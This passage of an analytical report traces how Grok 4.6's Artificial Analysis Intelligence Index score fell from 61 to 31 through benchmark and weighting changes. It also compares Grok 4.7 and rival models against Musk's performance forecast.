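Later in September, version 4.3 replaced 𝜏³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for a workflow, but none if the model breaks a rule, for example by changing a record it should have left alone. Artificial Analysis reported 66.7% for Grok 4.6, close behind GPT-6 Astra's 68.5%. Grok's result was worth almost a point more than its August result on 𝜏³-Banking.

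Grok 4.6's published score on version 4.3 of the index was 44. The change in Terminal-Bench lowered its score by about seven points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it succeeded in 34 of 198 attempts, or 17.2%.

#### From 88% to 17%

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media, all of which take many steps. Artificial Analysis also replaced the Terminus 2 harness with mini-SWE-agent, which it called "a minimal, model-agnostic harness". Some of the drop could therefore come from the harness rather than the tasks.

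Claude Opus 5's score fell much less after the same change. It scored 89% on version 2.1, level with Grok 4.6, and 49.0% on version 4.0. The older test had become too easy to show that Opus 5 could do nearly three times as many hard terminal tasks as Grok 4.6. A harness that suited Grok badly probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because Grok 4.6 was also well behind Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 when Grok ran in SpaceXAI's own harness.

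SpaceXAI might have trained Grok 4.6 on material close to version 2.1's public tasks, which would have raised its score on that version but done little for its score on the revised index. The more ordinary explanation, which could also be true alongside the first, is that Grok 4.6 was weaker at long tasks. In August it had already trailed both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, two tests of long programming work.

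#### New judges and a new way to fit ratings

Versions 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 kept the same tests but changed how Artificial Analysis rates office work. Version 4.3.1 introduced newer model judges. Version 4.3.2 replaced the ordinary Elo fit with Crowd-BT, a method that accounts for judges sometimes picking the wrong winner.

If the judges are right nine times in ten, an ordinary Elo fit shrinks a true gap of 241 points to 182, while Crowd-BT recovers the full 241. The models stay in nearly the same order, but the gaps between them change, so AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA ratings from August aren't on the same scale as those from October.

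Version 4.3.2 also anchored the GDPval-AA scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. This replaced the disputed rating for human experts, so readers can no longer tell from a score alone how a model compares with professionals.

### The August rivals on version 4.3

The tie with Sol didn't survive the revisions. Version 4.3 gives a direct comparison of the five models that had been within about three points of one another in August:

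| Model | August, version 4.1.1 | September, version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | 44 | −17 |
| Kimi K3 | about 60 | 44 | about −16 |

All five lost points, and Grok 4.6 lost the most. The spread from first to last grew from about three points to seven.

Two tests are enough to account for Sol's three-point lead over Grok 4.6. Sol's 39.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 added two points or slightly more to its lead, and its 28.2% on GDP.pdf added another 1.1. AA-Briefcase reduced the lead by almost half a point. Terminal-Bench also accounts for about three of the seven points between Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

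These are real differences in ability at hard terminal work and at reading long documents. They have little bearing on the office tasks for which Grok 4.6 had earned most of its praise, and it stayed ahead of Sol on those tasks. Sol therefore gave customers who had chosen Grok 4.6 in August for spreadsheets and memos no reason to regret their choice in September.

Among companies, SpaceXAI ranked fourth on version 4.2, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. By 4 September, Grok 4.6 had also left the Pareto frontier of score and cost, which then consisted of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Z.AI. On version 4.3, Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 at $0.25 per task. Grok 4.6 scored two points higher but cost $1.86 per task in September, about seven times as much. Artificial Analysis placed the older and terser Grok 4.5, not Grok 4.6, on the separate frontier of score against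 output tokens.

### Version 5.0

Artificial Analysis (2026) called version 5.0 its biggest upgrade since January. It renamed the categories to Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General, and gave each a quarter of the weight. Tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the index, up from 45% in version 4.3. The three tests the firm removed outright, GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, were all public.

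FrontierCode 2.0 is private, and like version 1.1 it tests whether a model's code changes are good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Automatic tests and a model judge check each change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Grok 4.6 scored 61.3% on version 1.1 and 19.8% on version 2.0, which Artificial Analysis ran itself.

In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model carries out 70 research tasks from five scientific fields by typing commands. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, and Grok 4.6 succeeded in 6 of the 210 attempts.

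HLE-Diamond is a selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Grok 4.6 answered 21.5% correctly, compared with 44.1% on the larger set the firm had used before.

By contrast, Grok 4.6's CritPt score rose from 19.7% on the full original set to 40.0% in version 5.0, which uses the 40 hardest problems of a revised edition. Although the selected problems are harder, the model can now run code while it works, which it couldn't do before, and CritPt's designers also revised the problems. In November, version 5.0.1 adopted the designers' improvements to the grading, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model.

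Version 5.0.2 exchanged Terminal-Bench 4.0 for version 4.1. Grok 4.6's result is 17.2% on both, and its total stayed at 31.

On the same day as version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, which tracks the capability of models over time on one continuous scale.

### Rebuilding the 31

Artificial Analysis lists all of Grok 4.6's results on the new tests, and with the weights of version 5.0.1 they give:

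| Measure | Grok 4.6's result | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Elo 1538, converted to 51.9% | 15% | 7.79 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 46.23% | 10% | 4.62 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40.0% | 10% | 4.00 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 67.0% | 5% | 3.35 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination rate | 60.26% | 5% | 3.01 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.8% | 15% | 2.97 |
| HLE-Diamond | 21.5% | 10% | 2.15 |
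| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 17.2% | 10% | 1.72 |
| GDP.pdf | 17.2% | 5% | 0.86 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 2.9% | 15% | 0.43 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **30.9** |

This sum is more reliable than the one for August because all ten results come from one page and Artificial Analysis states the conversion rule for AA-Briefcase. The only assumption is that version 5.0.2 kept the weights of version 5.0.1, and the match with the published score of 31 supports it.

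AA-Briefcase supplies a quarter of the points. The two terminal tests and FrontierCode together have 40% of the weight but supply only 5.1 points, a sixth of the total.

#### The xhigh setting

Grok 4.6 scored 31 at xhigh effort, a setting SpaceXAI had offered from the start. Its earlier score of 61 was at high effort. The difference in effort can't explain the fall, because more reasoning should raise a score if it has any effect.

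Raising the effort setting from high to xhigh probably made very little difference here. At high effort, Grok 4.6 scored 66.7% on AutomationBench-AA and, by SpaceXAI's figures, 1546 on AA-Briefcase and 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. At xhigh, it scored 67.0%, 1538 and 17.2%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so the difference there could easily be due to chance. Artificial Analysis lists no version 5 total for Grok 4.6 at high effort, but based on these results it would also be close to 31.

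#### Thirteen more points

Version 5.0 moved 30% of the weight again. Grok 4.6 had averaged about 52% on what was removed (GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and half of GDP.pdf) and averaged 11% on the replacements, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. This change lowered its score by more than 12 points. The harder exam questions lowered it by another 2.3 points, and the new version of CritPt raised it by 2.0.

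Together with September's changes, the whole fall looks like this:

| Index version | Grok 4.6 | Largest cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | |
| 4.2 | about 50 (estimate) | Weight moved from nearly solved tests to AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | 44 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5.0.1 and 5.0.2 | 31 | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science |

Version 5.0 did not lower every model's score. GPT-6 Astra rose four points, from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.0, while Grok 4.6 fell 13. The gap between the two models grew from nine points to about 26. The new tests are hard for Grok 4.6 in particular, and multiplying every September score by the same factor would get the ranking badly wrong.

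Version 5 has fewer tasks, so its total is slightly less precise. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for August under the same formula. CritPt, which now has only 40 problems, contributes nearly half of the sum of squares in that formula. The larger error matters when comparing models a point apart, but not for gaps as large as Astra's.

#### Sol on version 5

Sol and Grok 4.6 both have results on three of the tests in version 5, which together carry 30% of the weight. Sol's lead is worth a little over two points on Terminal-Bench and half a point on GDP.pdf, while Grok 4.6's lead on AA-Briefcase is worth 0.4. Overall, this puts Sol two to two and a half points ahead. The other 70% could widen or close that gap, but Grok 4.6 would need to outscore Sol across those tests to draw level again, and it had shown no such advantage on version 4.3.

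### Grok 4.7 and Musk's forecast

Around the launch of Grok 4.6, Musk promised "something special" in the next model. According to Axios, Grok 4.7 was due in three to four weeks, and Musk predicted that it would "exceed all current models".

SpaceXAI released it on 21 September, about a week and a half after the end of that window. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new and larger base model, followed by a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours. Grok 4.6 had been further training of an existing model, so this was the bigger technical step of the two. The prices stayed at $2 and $6. The announcement included these results:

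| Test | Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | Grok 4.6 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 71.0% (high) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (Elo) | 1657 | 1546 | 1487 | 1678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
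| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven tests and scored nearly twice as high on Terminal-Bench. It beat Sol on five, although the difference on Terminal-Bench is too small to be strong evidence. It beat Fable 5.1 on three and lost to it on four.

Musk's forecast was about "current" models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 after it, on 1 September. It's therefore fairer to compare Grok 4.7 first with the models on sale in August. One of these, Claude Opus 5, scored 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 11 points more than Grok 4.7, and 74% on DeepSWE in August, three points more. So the forecast was wrong as a claim about every kind of work, even if "current" meant only the August models. Grok 4.7 did beat the August models in legal work, scoring 19.6% to Opus 5's 11.7%.

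If "current" meant the models on sale when Grok 4.7 came out, the miss was much larger. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 4 September. SpaceXAI left Astra out of the main table and compared Grok 4.7 with it in separate charts. One of them shows Grok 4.7 ahead on GDPval, at 1695 to 1542. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1%. SpaceXAI described Grok 4.7 more modestly than Musk did, calling it "highly competitive in its class".

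Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* lists Grok 4.7 at 35 on version 5.0.1, where Astra had scored 57 in the version just before:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 35 | $7.77 | 24.5 |
| Grok 4.7, high | 35 | $6.18 | 21.1 |
| Grok 4.7, low | 31 | $2.92 | 9.9 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 31 | $4.68 | 13.0 |

Grok 4.7 scored four points higher than Grok 4.6, and about three of those points came from Terminal-Bench and AA-Briefcase. At low effort, it matched Grok 4.6's best score in less time and for 38% less money. Raising the effort from high to xhigh cost a quarter more and did not change the rounded score.

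SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models". Its price per token is at most half of Sol's, but the speed claim doesn't match how long the model takes to finish a task. At xhigh, Grok 4.7 takes 24.5 minutes, while Artificial Analysis gives a median of 11.7 minutes for models that cost more than $1 per million tokens on its blended measure. SpaceXAI may have meant tokens per second, but a model that generates tokens quickly can still take a long time to finish if it reasons at length.

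### SpaceXAI in December

Artificial Analysis now marks Grok 4.6 as deprecated, measures its speed less often and suggests Grok 4.7, which is still SpaceXAI's newest model on the site. Both models score well below 44, the median for their price group.

At the launch of version 5.0, the best models of the companies ahead of SpaceXAI included:

| Company | Model | Score on 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
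| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |

Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the successor to the model that Grok 4.6 had tied with, scored 55. The top of the ranking changes within weeks, so the models that led in October may no longer lead in December.

With Grok 4.7 at 35, SpaceXAI was 23 points behind Opus 5.5. In June, before Grok 4.5, it had been 22 points behind the leader on another version of the index. Distances on different versions don't compare exactly, but SpaceXAI was clearly no longer in the small group near the top that it had joined in August. Competitors' new models and the change of tests both contributed to this. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model from the August group was already far ahead of Grok 4.6 and stayed ahead of Grok 4.7. On AA-Briefcase,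 Grok 4.7 was only 21 Elo points behind Fable 5.1, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 47%. A company that buys a model for office projects might still find SpaceXAI close to the best, although the total of 35 doesn't show this.
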